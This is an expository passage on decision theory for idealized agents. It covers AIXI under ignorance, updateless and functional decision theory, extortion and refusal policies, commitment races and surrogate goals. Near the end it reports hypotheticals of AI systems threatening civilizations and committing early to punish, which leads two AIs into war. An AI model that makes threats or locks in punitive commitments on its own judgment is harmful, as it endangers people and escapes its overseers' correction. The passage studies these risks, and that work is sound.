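In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) connect worst-case reasoning to simplicity-based probabilities. They study AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter described in 2000. AIXI weights environments by simplicity and maximizes expected total reward. Some of the programs it considers eventually stop making predictions, and no general procedure can exclude them. Its probabilities for the next observation can therefore sum to less than 1.

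Researchers have usually interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to interpret it as total ignorance about what comes next. They calculate value under that ignorance with the Choquet integral, which for a bounded utility function equals the lowest expected value over all ways of assigning the missing probability.

In one example, an agent gets a reward of 1 per step from a safe action, or 2 from a perilous one that has a 50% chance each time of ending the predictions. The first step has a weight of 1/2, and each later step has half the weight of the one before. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1. Always choosing the perilous one is worth 2/3 if the end of the predictions means death. If it means ignorance, the worst the agent can get afterwards is 1 per step, so always choosing the perilous action is worth 4/3.

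Worst-case reasoning makes this agent bolder, because the worst reward it can get is better than death. If the worst reward were far below zero, the same reasoning would make it more cautious. The interpretation therefore determines whether the agent treats an unpredictable future like extinction, with a value of zero, or like the worst future it can conceive. The death interpretation has its own danger when an agent's rewards are all negative, and Wyeth and Hutter cite earlier work on "suicidal behavior" in such agents.

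Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function. Continuity means roughly that events have an arbitrarily small effect on utility if they happen late enough. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, a continuous utility function is also bounded, which avoids de Blanc's problem. But one premise of longtermism is that lives count equally whenever they occur, and an agent with such a function cannot count them that way. Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether the worst-case rule is right, and say that interpreting the gap as ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

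### Choosing a policy before the evidence

In another group of theories, the agent chooses a policy, meaning a plan that assigns an action to every observation it might make. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) recommends this approach. In updateless decision theory, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent compares policies using the probabilities it had before it observed anything.

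In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) reach similar verdicts by different reasoning. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. If a twin or an accurate predictor computes the same function, its output changes too. Unlike an EDT agent, their agent ignores mere correlations. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an EDT agent would not smoke, because smoking is evidence of the lesion. Their agent smokes, because the lesion does not depend on any prediction of its choice.

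Updateless choice creates a problem for the leverage penalty. Suppose an agent has *N* copies, and a powerful being will ask only one of them for five dollars and torture all the others if that copy refuses. Each copy has a 1/*N* chance of being asked. But all the copies follow the same policy, so if the policy is to refuse, all the others will be tortured. An agent comparing policies in advance therefore has no reason to discount that harm by 1/*N*.

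In 2014 Dai applied updateless reasoning to uncertainty about how much computation the universe can support. Dai's *Beyond Astronomical Waste* later summarized the argument. Suppose the universe is equally likely to support about 10^120 computer operations or an incomparably larger number. Tom accepts the total view, and Eve cares only about herself. They agree that Tom will give Eve his $1 million if the universe is small, and that Eve will give Tom $100,000 if it is vast. Eve gains $450,000 in expectation. Tom also favors the deal because money could do far more good in the vast universe.

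Suppose Tom and Eve each represent a moral view, and one person is uncertain between the two views. Before learning the size of the universe, Tom and Eve would have agreed to the same trade. If the person then finds out that the universe is small, updateless reasoning suggests honoring the agreement and giving the total view little influence. Someone representing a view on which suffering adds up without limit would have made the same trade, so the person would also have less reason to work on s-risks. MacAskill's footnote about where a proponent of an unbounded view would choose to have influence suggests a similar conclusion.

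Dai found the conclusion counterintuitive and did not endorse it, and later wrote that a total utilitarian might reject the argument. The obvious objection is that nobody made the agreement. But a person who rejects all such trades can end up with a plan that is worse than some alternative according to every moral view they take seriously.

### Threats

These theories bear on very bad outcomes most directly through threats. Suppose someone tells an agent to pay 1 or suffer 100. Once the threat is made, paying looks better. But if threateners can predict what the agent will do, a policy of refusing may deter most of them. The table shows the agent's losses for every thousand people who would threaten an agent that pays.

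| Share who threaten and punish regardless | Loss if the agent always pays | Loss if the agent always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents who follow their theory resist extortion in blackmail dilemmas. Refusing is better if fewer than 1 in 100 blackmailers carry on regardless. A causal decision theorist can also see the benefit of refusing, but only beforehand, when it can still prepare. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes an agent that is about to have its source code stolen and would benefit from paying for a way to bind itself to refusing.

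The decision rule therefore affects how probable the outcomes are. Refusing to pay makes threats rarer, but it also raises the chance of suffering a threatened harm of 100 from zero to the share of threateners who carry out the threat anyway. If the price is 1, a cautious agent that uses Buchak's rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² would refuse only if that share were below about 0.5%. The condition is much stricter for astronomical harms. If the harm were 10^12 and the price still 1, refusing would have the higher expected value only if fewer than one in a trillion threateners carried out the threat. But an agent known for paying can't expect the price to stay low. If threateners demanded 90 to refrain from a harm of 100, refusing would have the higher expected value unless more than 90% of them carried out the threat.

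A policy of refusal also needs a definition of a threat. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI could protect itself by publicly changing its goals so that it would hate to give in to blackmail. But the AI might still want to pay some enemies to become allies, and it is hard to write a utility function that distinguishes a bribe from a ransom.

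The essay *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* questions whether functional decision theory competes with CDT and EDT. It treats functional decision theory as being about which commitments are worth having, and the other two as being about what to do in a given situation. This seems to fit the threat case, since someone can accept every number in the table and still think that an agent that hasn't committed to refusing should pay once threatened.

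### Agents that commit first

The table treats the share of threateners who carry on regardless as a fixed fact. But threateners can choose policies too, and one who commits to punishing every refusal leaves the agent with a different problem. These are the agent's losses:

| | Threatener gives up if the agent will refuse | Threatener has committed to carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | 1 | 1 |
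| Agent refuses | 0 | 100 |

If the agent learns of the threatener's commitment before settling its own policy, paying is better. Each side therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* compares this to the game of Chicken, in which the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both drivers do it at once, they crash, which corresponds to a loss of 100 in the table.

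Becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once, and Kokotajlo argues that agents have an incentive to do it early, before they have thought carefully. This can end badly even if no one is malicious. In his example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define a fair bargain differently. When they meet, each regards the other's demands as bullying, and they end up at war. Kokotajlo is not certain that this is a serious problem in practice and does not estimate how likely it is.

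*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that a rational AI would threaten only civilizations that have not irrevocably committed to retaliating, because threatening the others would gain it nothing. This works if the AI learns of the commitment before making its own. Otherwise, retaliation adds a second disaster to the one the AI threatened. Other researchers have suggested a waiting period in which agents can compare their commitments and withdraw them before they become binding.

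The Center on Long-Term Risk describes work on limiting the damage when deterrence fails. One approach is to give an AI a "surrogate goal", an added preference meant to make others threaten something harmless instead of what matters. For example, the AI might be as unwilling to see a worthless object destroyed as to see people tortured. If someone then carries out a threat against the object, nobody suffers. The method requires that threateners find the object at least as good a target as the people, and that the AI give in no more often than before. If it gave in more often, the protection would come with extra concessions.
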